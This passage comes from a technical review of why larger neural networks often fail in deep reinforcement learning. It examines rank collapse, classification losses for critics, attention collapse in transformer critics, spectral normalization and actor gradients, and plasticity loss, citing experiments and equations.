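The same researchers also trained simulated robots offline, using only a fixed dataset of up to a billion transitions. They enlarged the networks of a SAC-based algorithm 35-fold, to 591 million parameters. This helped on some tasks, but performance often levelled off or got worse, and the algorithm never mastered the hardest task, which involved eight cubes. Methods that shortened the chain of predictions did better than the enlarged networks while using the original ones, which had four 1,024-unit layers. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which does not use bootstrapped targets, also did much better than the standard methods on a humanoid maze task.

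*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) likewise reports that using several real rewards per target helps on long offline tasks. Such tasks have difficulties besides bootstrapping. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) finds that the actor also becomes less sensitive to its goal as the goal gets further away. But accumulated error is still a plausible reason why extra capacity can be wasted, since a larger critic can fit its targets more closely without making them more accurate.

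### Effective rank

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that bootstrapping makes a large critic behave like a small one. They looked at the outputs of the critic's last hidden layer, which the final layer combines into a Q-value. Let $\Phi$ be a table of these outputs, with a row for each sampled state and action and a column for each of the layer's $d$ units. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$ measure how strongly the outputs use each independent direction. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of their sum:

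$$\mathrm{srank}_\delta(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\right\}, \qquad \delta = 0.01.$$

For example, a layer of four units with singular values 60, 39.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an effective rank of 2. When Kumar's team trained DQN critics offline on Atari, a layer with 512 units often ended with an effective rank between 20 and 100.

Their explanation starts from gradient descent's known tendency to fit targets with a few strong directions. This also happens in supervised learning, where it can help a network generalize. But a bootstrapped critic produces its own next targets. Those targets have already lost some detail, and the critic loses more when it fits them.

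A simplified version of their model shows how the loss can compound. Each round of fitting keeps a fraction $g/(g+c)$ of each component of the target, where $g$ measures how easily the critic learns that component and $c$ is the strength of the preference for simple solutions. With $c=1$, a component with $g=9$ keeps 90% and one with $g=1$ keeps 50%. If the critic refitted its own output five times, it would keep 59% of the easy component and 3% of the hard one. Real training adds reward information in every round, so the rank does not always fall, but Kumar and colleagues proved that it tends to fall under certain simplifying assumptions.

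In their experiments, the rank collapsed in critics with bootstrapped targets but not in critics that learned from complete observed returns, which supported the link to bootstrapping. It collapsed even when the policy stayed fixed or when they restarted the critic from random weights before each round of fitting. More updates per environment step made the rank collapse sooner, and four times as much offline data did not prevent the collapse.

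If low rank causes poor performance, raising it should help. Kumar's team added a penalty, $\sigma_{\max}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2$, that pushes the largest and smallest singular values closer together. It improved offline DQN on all 16 Atari games they tested, by a median of 74.5%. In online training, it raised the median score of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. They acknowledged that the penalty does not remove the underlying cause of the low rank.

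A larger DeepMind study, *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), found that the link between rank and performance depends heavily on the settings. When the researchers tested one algorithm with small batches and a few learning rates, critics with higher rank scored higher on Atari. When they included more models and settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed.

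In a test of 256 configurations on two Atari games, rank correlated strongly with performance for networks with ReLU units but not for those with tanh units, whose output varies smoothly between −1 and 1. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping alone does not explain the collapse. They attributed the low rank and poor scores late in offline training to large numbers of dead ReLU units, which output zero for every input. Rank also fell sharply in the first few updates, without harming performance. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says it is still unclear how dead units and rank are causally related, although a very low rank at the end of training is a reliable sign that a critic has underfitted its data.

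In 2026 Bu and colleagues found that critics can keep learning after their rank falls. On HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the units in their wide critics were nearly inactive, yet returns kept rising through 60,000 steps. When they continued one run to 200,000 steps, its return fell to less than half its best value, so the damage may come later. On Walker2d, a fall in rank after learning had begun predicted divergence about as well as fast-growing value estimates did. Low rank can therefore be a useful warning sign, but there is little evidence that it is the main reason large critics fail.

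### Training the critic as a classifier

Squared error may also be a poor way to fit bootstrapped targets. Large image and language models learn mostly by classification, in which the network assigns probabilities to a set of classes. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) trained critics the same way. They divided the range of possible values into bins with centres $z_1, \dots, z_m$. The critic outputs a probability $\hat p_i$ for each bin, and its Q-value is the average $\sum_i \hat p_i z_i$.

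Each numerical target then has to become a set of probabilities $p_i$. The target of 12.88 from the earlier TD example lies between bins centred at 12 and 13. The "two-hot" method gives them probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, which average exactly 12.88. HL-Gauss, the method that worked best, places a bell curve at 12.88 and gives each bin the area of the curve above it. With the recommended width of 0.75 bins, the probabilities are about 3% for 11, 27% for 12, 49% for 13, 19% for 14 and 2% for 15. The critic then minimizes the cross-entropy

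$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log \hat p_i,$$

which is lowest when its probabilities match the target's. The target still contains the critic's prediction for the next state, so this changes how the critic fits a bootstrapped target but does not remove the bootstrapping.

An older method, C51, predicts how likely each possible return is, instead of starting from a single average. To make its training target, it takes the predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies the returns by the discount factor, adds the reward, and reassigns the probabilities to the bins. On 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss beat C51, and both beat squared error. Two-hot did worse than squared error, so cross-entropy does not help with every kind of target.

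Farebrother and colleagues then tried HL-Gauss with larger networks in several settings:

| Setting | Network size | HL-Gauss compared with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single Atari games, online | 1 to 8 parallel copies ("experts") of one layer | About 30% better at every size, with a similar trend |
| 63 variants of Asteroids, online | Under 2 million to 44 million parameters | Scores rose slightly in the larger networks instead of falling sharply |
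| 40 Atari games with one network, offline | Up to 80 million parameters | Scores kept rising after those with squared error levelled off |
| Wordle, offline | 125 million parameters | About 40% better |
| Simulated kitchen robot, offline | 60 million parameters | Peak performance 67% higher |

The Asteroids and 40-game tests are the best evidence that the loss function can limit network size. The Wordle and robot tests used only one network size, and the single-game test found a benefit that did not depend on size. The Asteroids test is especially informative because large critics did badly even though the agent used IMPALA, which trains its policy with a score-function gradient and does not use the critic's gradient with respect to actions.

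The researchers also trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the values that Stockfish, a strong chess program, had assigned to moves. Transformers trained with HL-Gauss did better than those trained with single-bin labels, and nearly matched AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, when it used 400 search simulations per move. But Stockfish's values were fixed before training, so the chess test did not involve bootstrapping.

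Cross-entropy itself seems to provide most of the benefit. When Farebrother's team kept the bins but trained the resulting Q-value with squared error, they saw no gain. HL-Gauss was less affected by random noise in the rewards, and its advantage on Atari disappeared when they removed the randomness from the games.

A further test used SARSA, whose target uses the action recorded in the data instead of the action the critic currently rates highest. SARSA still bootstraps, but it evaluates a fixed policy. With SARSA, HL-Gauss lost most of its advantage. This suggests that cross-entropy helps mainly when a changing policy keeps moving the targets, and that it does much less to counter errors that bootstrapping passes from one prediction to another under a fixed policy.

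### Transformer critics and attention collapse

Transformers fail as critics in a different way from other networks. *TQL* (Transformer Q-Learning; Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 25 offline robot tasks that involved moving cubes, handling household objects and solving a button puzzle. The critic tre each number in the state and action as a separate token, and an extra "value" token gathers information from the others to produce the Q-value. The critics had two transformer layers and 0.4 to 26 million parameters, and they learned from ordinary bootstrapped targets with squared error.

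Larger critics generally did worse. On the tasks with two cubes, average success fell from 46% to 6%. The large critics' value estimates also jumped suddenly between similar actions.

The researchers traced this to the attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from every other token. The weights $A_{ij}$ for token $i$ add up to 1, and their entropy measures how widely they spread:

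$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\log A_{ij}.$$

With 40 tokens, for example, the entropy is $\ln 40 \approx 3.7$ if attention is spread equally across them and 0 if it all goes to one. The entropy fell as the critics grew and was close to zero in the largest ones, which used a few of the numbers that describe the state and action and mostly ignored the rest. It fell least on the button puzzles, where larger transformers did slightly better than smaller ones.

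To prevent the collapse, Dong and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards higher entropy. The strength of this reward automatically rises when the entropy is below a chosen target and falls when it is above. Each layer has its own strength, with a separate one for the value token. With this control, performance rose by up to 43% from the smallest critic to the largest, while the performance of the other methods they scaled up fell by 10.6% on average. TQL's largest critic succeeded in 40% of attempts across the 25 tasks, compared with 34% for the best earlier method.

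Removing the entropy control from the largest critic brought back the collapse. The control worked less well when it used a fixed reward for high entropy instead of a target, or a single strength for the whole network. A deeper transformer, with four layers and about the same number of parameters, still collapsed without the control, while TQL's success rate fell only from 67% to 66%. Methods that stabilize transformers in supervised learning, including one based on spectral normalization, helped but did not consistently prevent the collapse.

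The comparison with other methods probably overstates TQL's advantage at large sizes. Dong's team tuned the entropy target for each group of tasks and chose a separate learning rate for their largest critic, while two of the other methods kept their published settings at every size. Some of the other methods' decline may come from settings chosen for smaller networks, as with the large PPO policies that Henderson and colleagues tested. But this does not explain why controlling the entropy made such a difference to the same transformer.

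It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from bootstrapping. TQL trains its policy by minimizing $-Q(s,a)$ for the action the policy chooses, along with a term that keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset. The first term sends a gradient through the critic into the policy, so a jagged critic can train the policy to choose bad actions as well as produce bad targets for itself. Dong and colleagues used both bootstrapped targets and this policy update in all their transformer experiments, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

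## The actor's gradient through the critic, proposed as the cause in 2021

Five years before Dong and colleagues' transformer experiments, Bjorck and colleagues blamed the gradient through the critic for the failure of large networks in SAC and DDPG. They argued that in a deep critic, a small change in the action can cause a very large change in the Q-value, so the actor receives gradients too large to learn from.

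### The 2021 experiments

The researchers first suspected overfitting. An image classifier trains on more than a million different pictures, but their agents had only 500,000 samples and had to behave sensibly long before collecting them all. A large network might memorize so little data.

Bjorck and colleagues trained DrQ, a version of SAC for image inputs, on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs per setting. DrQ's convolutional layers turn each observation into 50 numbers, which go to two separate "heads", the actor and the critic. The researchers changed only the heads between experiments and left all other settings at DrQ's original values, which had been chosen for small heads.

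Going from two hidden layers to four helped on some tasks and hurt on many others. Replacing the layers with residual, normalized blocks lowered the score on most tasks, in some cases to almost nothing. When a run crashed, the researchers used its score from before the crash, so the damage was probably worse than the averages show.

They then examined one of the failures, on a task where the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright. Over five runs, the large and small critics started with similar TD losses on the replay buffer, but the large critic's loss then rose steeply. The gradients of both the actor and the critic also grew, with sharp spikes, especially in the actor. TD loss can rise when an agent improves, because higher returns mean larger values and larger errors, but this agent wasn't improving. The rising loss is good evidence against simple overfitting, at least on this task,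 because a critic that overfits should match its training data better than a small critic does and so have a lower loss.

The fix came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, scores them. The generator learns from gradients that pass through the discriminator, much as an actor learns from gradients that pass through its critic. GAN researchers had stabilized this training with spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Bjorck and colleagues applied it to every linear layer in the actor and critic heads except the first and last.

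The effect was clearest in a DDPG agent, which they tested on five tasks. The scores below, out of a maximum of 1,000, are averages over ten runs after 500,000 frames.

| Task | Small networks | Large networks | Large networks with spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, catch | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker, walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper, stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
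| Reacher, easy target | 756 | 77 | 802 |

The unnormalized networks still performed poorly with more training. After a million frames, the large walker agent scored 57 without normalization and 958 with it.

With DrQ, the large normalized networks averaged 782 across the 15 tasks, compared with 641 for the small ones. This comparison may overstate their advantage, because the small networks did worse in these runs than in the results that DrQ's creators had supplied, some of which came from fewer runs. Against the creators' results, the large networks still won on 13 of the 15 tasks, but their average advantage was about 30 points instead of 141.

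The comparison also changed both size and normalization, because the large networks had spectral normalization and the small ones did not. Bjorck and colleagues varied size alone in one small experiment, on a cartpole task with sparse rewards. They kept the normalization and added more blocks, and performance rose or at least did not fall. So spectral normalization clearly repaired the large networks, but it is uncertain how much larger networks help on these tasks.

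### Why depth could produce large gradients

Suppose the critic is a plain network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_N$ and ReLU units between them. By the chain rule, the gradient of its output with respect to its input $x$ is

$$\nabla_x Q = W_1^{\top} D_1 W_2^{\top} D_2 \cdots D_{N-1} W_N^{\top},$$

where $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit in layer $i$ and a 0 for every inactive one. Multiplying a vector by $W_i^{\top}$ can lengthen it by a factor of at most $\sigma_{\max}(W_i)$, the largest singular value of that matrix. Multiplying by $D_i$ only sets some entries to zero, so it never lengthens the vector. The action is part of the input, which gives

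$$\lVert \nabla_a Q \rVert \le \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_{\max}(W_i).$$

If every layer has a largest singular value of 1.5, the limit on the critic's slope is about 5 for four layers and about 26 for eight. Backpropagation multiplies the critic's gradient by the actor's own derivatives, so a steep critic can produce large gradients for all of the actor's weights.

Spectral normalization replaces each $W_i$ with $W_i/\sigma_{\max}(W_i)$. Every factor in the product is then 1, so the limit is also 1, however many layers the critic has. Computing the largest singular value exactly at every step would be slow, so the method estimates it by multiplying a stored vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector toward the direction the matrix stretches most. Because the weights change slowly, one such multiplication per step is usually enough to keep the estimate current.

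The measurements on cartpole are consistent with this account. In the large network without spectral normalization, the largest singular value of the second layer increased greatly during training. The gradients stayed stable with normalization.

But the limit of 1 does not apply to the networks that Bjorck and colleagues actually used. The derivative of a residual block $x + F(x)$ is the identity matrix plus the derivative of $F$. Even if normalization limits the branch $F$ to a factor of 1, the block as a whole can amplify a change by $1 + 1 = 2$. Four such blocks can amplify it by $2^4 = 16$. (The paper counts the first and last layers together as one block, so its critic may have only three residual blocks, with a limit of 8.)

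Layer normalization can raise the limit further, because it can amplify small changes tenfold when a layer's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1. The first and last layers also had no spectral normalization, so their singular values could still grow. The researchers deliberately exempted these two layers because a critic that cannot amplify anything might be unable to represent large Q-values.

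These are upper limits, and the real amplification may be far smaller. The proof covers a simpler network than the one in the experiments, so the evidence that spectral normalization kept the actor's gradients small comes from the measurements. Spectral normalization may also have helped in some other way.

### Spectral normalization without an actor

*Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to DQN and C51, neither of which has an actor. Normalizing only the second-to-last layer raised DQN's median score on 54 Atari games from 119% to 178% of human performance. C51's score rose from 182% to 248%, above the 227% published for Rainbow, a much more complex agent.

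Gogianu and colleagues tested whether smoother critics score higher, as they should if smoothness explains the benefit of spectral normalization. They used 2,400 agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and recorded the steepest slope of each agent's Q-values with respect to the state. Scores improved even though spectral normalization often left the critic no smoother and sometimes made it less smooth. The link between smoothness and score was strong in one game and absent in another. A gradient penalty, which enforces smoothness directly, generally hurt performance.

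They proposed that spectral normalization works mainly by changing the size of the training steps. Their agents used Adam, a standard optimizer that keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of its square. With learning rate $\eta$, and leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

$$\Delta W = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Let $\rho$ be the product of the largest singular values of the normalized layers. Spectral normalization divides the gradients by roughly $\rho$, which changes the update to

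$$\Delta W = \eta\,\frac{m/\rho}{\sqrt{v}/\rho + \epsilon} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \rho\,\epsilon}.$$

As the weights grow, $\rho$ grows and the steps shrink. For a weight with $\sqrt{v} = \epsilon$, increasing $\rho$ from 1 to 4 cuts the step by 60%.

Gogianu and colleagues tested this by dividing the gradients by $\rho$ before passing them to Adam, without changing the network itself. This recovered the benefit of spectral normalization, and multiplying Adam's $\epsilon$ by $\rho$ worked about as well. Dividing the gradients helped even when they used the singular values of every hidden layer, a setting in which actual spectral normalization failed to train. DQN can therefore get the benefit without a limit on the critic's slope.

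In *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2022) obtained a similar result for PPO with several cooperating agents, whose policies also learn without a gradient through the critic. They normalized parts of a small critic with 64 units per layer. The critic's gradients became steadier and the agents won more battles on two difficult StarCraft maps with sparse rewards, but final performance hardly changed in a simulated warehouse. With only four runs per setting, this is modest further evidence that spectral normalization can help a critic learn even when no actor uses its gradient.

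Even the comparison with GANs supports the 2021 explanation less than it first appears to. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, a 2023 work that returns to the DQN experiments, reports that spectral normalization also interacts with the optimizer's settings in GANs, so its success in GANs does not prove that it works by limiting the gradient the generator receives.

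Bjorck and colleagues regarded DQN as fundamentally different because it never uses the critic's gradient with respect to the action. They also used $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, while deep reinforcement learning often uses much larger values. When $\epsilon$ is that small, $\rho\epsilon$ rarely matters. But spectral normalization can slow learning even when $\epsilon$ has no effect. A normalized layer uses $W/\sigma_{\max}(W)$, so after the weights double in size, a step of the same length changes the layer's output only half as much.

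The large and small networks in the 2021 experiments had the same learning rate, 0.001. A lower rate might have prevented some of the failures, as it might have for Henderson and colleagues' large PPO policies. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from smaller gradients into the actor and how much from slower learning.

### The critic's rising loss

The actor's gradient does not directly explain why the critic's loss rose on cartpole, because it passes through the critic but updates only the actor's weights. The TD loss updates the critic's weights and the convolutional layers.

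A large update might also do harm indirectly, by pushing the actor toward actions that the critic overrates. Those actions would then appear in the critic's next targets, $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, and raise them. The critic's weights would grow to fit the higher targets, which would make its slope steeper and the next actor update worse. This would combine the gradient through the critic with the bootstrapping problem.

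The problem could also start in the critic. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw value estimates rise far above their possible maximum in DQN, which has no actor. If the same thing happened on cartpole, the large actor gradients would result from a critic that was already failing. The published curves show the two problems developing together, and the fix changed both the actor and the critic, so its success doesn't show which problem came first.

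Large gradients are not always harmful, either. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the actor's updates would be almost the same if all its gradients were 26 times larger throughout training. Sudden spikes are more of a problem because Adam's running averages take time to adjust. The cartpole runs had such spikes.

Two more experiments would help separate these possibilities. One would limit only the gradient that reaches the actor and leave the critic's training unchanged. The other would train a large critic on the actions of a fixed policy, and if the critic's loss still rose, the actor's gradient could not be the cause. Bjorck and colleagues ran neither experiment, so the best remaining evidence comes from comparing algorithms that use this gradient with algorithms that don't.

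### Dreamer, which stopped using the gradient

Bjorck and colleagues suggested that Dreamer might also benefit from smoothing, because it too trains one network with gradients that pass through others. Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. It then trains the actor and critic on predicted sequences of events instead of real ones.

Dreamer's third version, DreamerV3, no longer trains the actor this way. It uses Reinforce, the basic score-function method, for both discrete and continuous actions (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*).

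DreamerV3 also works with large networks. The researchers trained it at six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on the survival game Crafter and on one task in a 3D maze. Scores rose with every increase in size, and the larger agents needed less experience to reach a given score. The researchers kept the other settings the same throughout, whereas in many earlier attempts to scale up, people had to retune the agent at each size.

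The 2021 explanation would predict this, but DreamerV3 differs from SAC in many other ways. Its critic learns by classification, using the two-hot targets that Farebrother and colleagues later compared with HL-Gauss, and those targets combine up to 16 steps of predicted rewards. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), layer normalization also makes its larger models more robust.

The world model is probably the most important difference. Like Ota and colleagues' OFENet, it has a richer training signal than reward, because it learns to reconstruct the agent's observations. Hafner and colleagues stopped either this task or the reward and value predictions from shaping the agent's internal features, and found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction task. Some of the benefit of 400 million parameters may therefore come from better prediction of the world, so it is weak evidence about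 whether a larger actor or critic would help by itself.

Larger versions of DreamerV3 don't always do better either. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, a 2025 paper on robot control, tested a larger DreamerV3 on two simulated walking robots. The larger model did better on the two-legged Walker but worse on a four-legged robot. These tasks resemble the ones on which large SAC and DDPG networks failed, so removing the gradient through the critic is not enough to make larger networks reliably better on them.

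### REPPO, which brought it to on-policy learning

Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) made the opposite change in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, REPPO, learns on-policy like PPO but trains its actor with the gradient through the critic.

The 2021 paper first illustrated the appeal and danger of this gradient with a small optimization problem, in which a cloud of random points had to move toward the peak of a known two-dimensional function. Score-function updates were noisy and often went in the wrong direction. Following the slope of a small network that had learned the function from 1,024 examples gave much steadier progress. A network trained on only 32 examples also gave steady updates, but its slope was less accurate and could lead to the wrong place, so low noise is useful only if the critic is roughly accurate.

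REPPO collects 131,072 transitions with its current policy and calculates the critic's targets once, from many real rewards and some of the critic's predictions. The targets stay fixed until the next batch, so they don't shift each time the critic is updated. REPPO trains the critic on these targets with the HL-Gauss loss.

The actor follows the critic's slope only while the new policy stays close to the one that collected the data. If $d$ is the KL divergence between the old and new policies in a given state, its loss is

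$$L(\phi) = \begin{cases} -Q(s,a) + \alpha \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s) & \text{if } d < 0.1, \\ \beta\, d & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line raises the Q-value, and its $\alpha$ term keeps the policy random enough to explore. The second line pulls the policy back once it has moved too far. The algorithm adjusts the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ automatically.

Across more than 30 simulated robot tasks, REPPO scored higher than PPO overall and trained more reliably. About four in five of its runs reached a high score and never fell below it, roughly 40 percentage points more than with PPO. To test the effect of the gradient through the critic, Voelcker and colleagues replaced it with two kinds of score-function update, leaving the rest of REPPO unchanged, and both versions did worse.

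Removing the limit on policy change hurt performance most and was the only change that made REPPO perform worse than PPO. Removing HL-Gauss also hurt considerably, while removing layer normalization made little difference except with smaller batches. This suggests that the gradient becomes dangerous when the actor moves to actions where the critic has little data and the critic's slope is unreliable.

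REPPO's networks are 512 units wide, and its critic has about four layers. Its results therefore show that the gradient through the critic can be more stable than the alternative in networks of ordinary size, but not whether this holds for a critic as deep as the one that failed in 2021.

### A 106-million-parameter actor

A very large actor can also learn from the critic's gradient. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies, which build each action from zero by repeatedly adding a small learned adjustment and some random noise, typically over 16 steps. This lets the policy represent several quite different good actions for the same state, which an ordinary actor can't easily do.

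The usual way to train such a policy sends the critic's gradient back through all 16 steps, as if they were one very deep network. The new method, AMDP, calculates the critic's gradient once, at the finished action. It then trains the actor to predict a scaled version of that gradient from partly finished versions of the action. The critic's gradient still determines what the actor learns, but as a fixed regression target, so it does not pass back through the steps. With 16 steps, updates took about a tenth as long as with the usual method.

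Most of the experiments used actors with about 290,000 parameters. Thilges and colleagues also tried actors with 2.7 million parameters and, on four humanoid walking tasks, a ten-block residual network with 106 million. The largest actor trained without changes to the other settings, but it did not perform much better. As with REPPO, on-policy training worked much worse without a limit on how much the policy could change in each update.

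The critic stayed at three layers of 512 units throughout, so the experiment doesn't test the main claim of 2021. Its result is consistent with the bound on the gradient, which depends on the critic's depth and not on the actor's size. It also gives little reason to enlarge the actor alone, which agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that SAC gained much more from a better critic than from a better actor.

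### Whether the gradient is necessary or sufficient for failure

Large networks can fail without the actor's gradient through the critic. In Gogianu and colleagues' tests on MinAtar, shallow DQN networks improved as they became wider, but deeper ones stopped improving with either depth or width. PQN, a more recent algorithm without an actor, also gets worse when its network is too deep. Farebrother and colleagues' large critics did badly on Asteroids without this gradient.

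This gradient isn't sufficient to make large networks perform worse, either. Bjorck and colleagues' normalized agents still trained their actors through a large critic, and most of them did better than the small agents. Wang and colleagues' contrastive agents also use this gradient, and they improve with networks far deeper than any in the 2021 study.

The gradient may still make a failure worse, because a DDPG actor that follows a wrong gradient can keep going until it reaches actions the critic was never trained on. That could explain why the large DDPG agents collapsed to scores near zero while the deeper DQN agents only stopped improving, although the tasks and networks were too different to compare directly.

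## Loss of the ability to learn as data change

Another possible explanation, which would apply with or without an actor, is that networks gradually lose their ability to learn. This would hurt an agent more than an image classifier, because an agent's learning problem keeps changing.

A classifier sees the same pictures with the same labels throughout training, but an agent's data change with its policy. A robot that keeps falling over collects data about lying on the ground, and once it can walk, most of its data are about walking. The targets also change. The true values rise because a better policy earns more reward from the same state, and bootstrapped targets shift whenever the critic's weights do. An agent that finds a new source of reward late in training has to revise many of its predictions quickly.

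Plasticity is a network's ability to fit new targets. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define its loss as the point when a network can no longer optimize its objective as well as a newly initialized one. Plasticity loss is different from forgetting, since a network can still perform well on old tasks but be slow to learn new ones.

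The simplest cause of plasticity loss is dead ReLU units. No gradient passes through a dead unit, so its incoming weights stop changing, and only a change in earlier layers can revive it.

Loss of plasticity can explain why reinforcement learning mostly uses small networks only if large networks lose more plasticity than small ones or are harmed more by losing it.

### Capacity loss

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the ability to fit new targets directly. They gave a partly trained network $g$ a new function $f$ to imitate and trained it for a fixed number of steps, which changed its weights to $\theta'$. They then measured the remaining error:

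$$C = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\big(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x)\big)^2\right].$$

If $C$ rises during training, the network is losing what they called capacity.

One test used 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The targets were the outputs of a randomly initialized network, so they had nothing to do with the digits. The researchers trained each network on these targets, then used a new random network to generate the next set and continued training from the same weights, for 30 sets in all. The final error tended to rise from one set to the next, most of all in the smaller networks. In networks with about a million parameters, or a thousand per image, the error tended to fall instead.

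The same team tested saved copies of DQN and two of its successors from different points in their Atari training. In most games, later copies were modestly worse at fitting random targets. The decline was greatest in games with rare rewards, where the outputs of the last hidden layer sometimes collapsed toward zero. An extra loss that kept some functions of this layer close to their starting values helped a DQN variant score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it had previously earned nothing. The extra loss slowed learning in some other games, but doubling the layer's width reduced or removed the slowdown.

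In these results, larger networks kept more of their ability to learn, which is evidence against plasticity loss as a reason to keep networks small. The standard DQN has fewer than two parameters per transition in a buffer of a million transitions, whereas the networks that avoided the loss in the digit test had a thousand per image.

### The primacy bias and resets

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues studied how early training affects later learning. They collected 100 samples from a four-legged running task and updated a SAC agent 100,000 times on those samples alone. The agent then trained normally on almost a million new samples but never recovered.

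That setup is unrealistic, but SAC also learned poorly in a milder version with nine updates per environment step. A newly initialized agent given the failed agent's data learned the task quickly, so the data were good enough but the old network could not learn from them.

Nikishin and colleagues called this tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias. To counter it, they reinitialized some or all of an agent's layers at regular intervals while keeping its replay buffer. On the DeepMind Control Suite, resets every 200,000 steps raised SAC's average score from 501 to 656 and DrQ's from 569 to 762. These averages exclude the top and bottom quarters of the results, and the uncertainty ranges for SAC overlap. Resets helped more at higher update-to-data ratios, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score.

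Resets are a good remedy, but an improvement after a reset does not prove that gradual plasticity loss was the cause, because a reset removes several problems at once. It revives dead units, shrinks large weights, and discards value estimates that have diverged. Nikishin and colleagues found DrQ runs in which the critic's estimates were still far too high after hundreds of thousands of steps, and resets gave the agent another chance to find a stable solution.

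The main experiments varied the number of updates but kept each algorithm's usual network. They show that the primacy bias affects small networks, but not whether it affects large ones more.

### Dormant neurons

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted the units (or neurons) that had become inactive. They scored each unit by comparing its average activity with the average for its layer. If $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ for input $x$, and the layer has $H$ units, the score is

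$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|}.$$

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. For example, four units with average outputs of 3, 2.9, 2 and 0.1 have scores of 1.5, 1.45, 1 and 0.05. With $\tau = 0.1$, only the last is dormant. With $\tau = 0$, only units that always output zero are dormant.

The share of dormant units rose steadily as DQN trained on Atari. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The share fell with fixed labels, but jumped each time they shuffled the labels during training. When they trained DQN offline on a fixed dataset, dormancy still increased with the usual bootstrapped targets but decreased with fixed random targets. This suggests that changing targets, rather than changing inputs, cause most of the dormancy.

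Dormant units mostly stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect the agent's score. They were therefore contributing nothing to it, though their becoming dormant could still have done harm. In another test, the researchers trained a DQN with many dormant units to imitate a better agent, and its performance got worse as training went on, while a newly initialized network kept improving.

The proposed remedy, ReDo, regularly gives dormant units new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. The network's output hardly changes at first, but the units can learn again. DQN normally collapsed at higher update-to-data ratios, and ReDo prevented this on 17 Atari games. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter also reduced dormancy and improved scores, though less than ReDo did.

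Sokar and colleagues also doubled and quadrupled the width of DQN's layers. The share of dormant units was about the same at every width, and DQN's score improved slightly at most. With ReDo, wider networks did better, so dormancy may have stopped them from using their extra units.

### Several causes at once

Dead units do not explain every case of plasticity loss. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested dead units, large weights and low rank as possible causes, with largely negative results. Lyle and colleagues argued in 2024 that several independent mechanisms cause plasticity loss, so fixing one can leave the others in place.

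One mechanism is a shift in the inputs to a layer's units. After the labels in a classification experiment were abruptly changed, the network first had to unlearn its confident old answers. Large updates pushed the inputs to many units in the same direction for every training example, which left some units dead. Others received only positive inputs, so their ReLUs passed everything through unchanged. Gradients still flow through these units, but the network becomes less able to represent complicated functions.

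Another mechanism is weight growth. Larger weights can make the loss change too sharply for stable training. In a network with layer normalization, they can also make each update less effective, because a step of the same size changes them by a smaller fraction.

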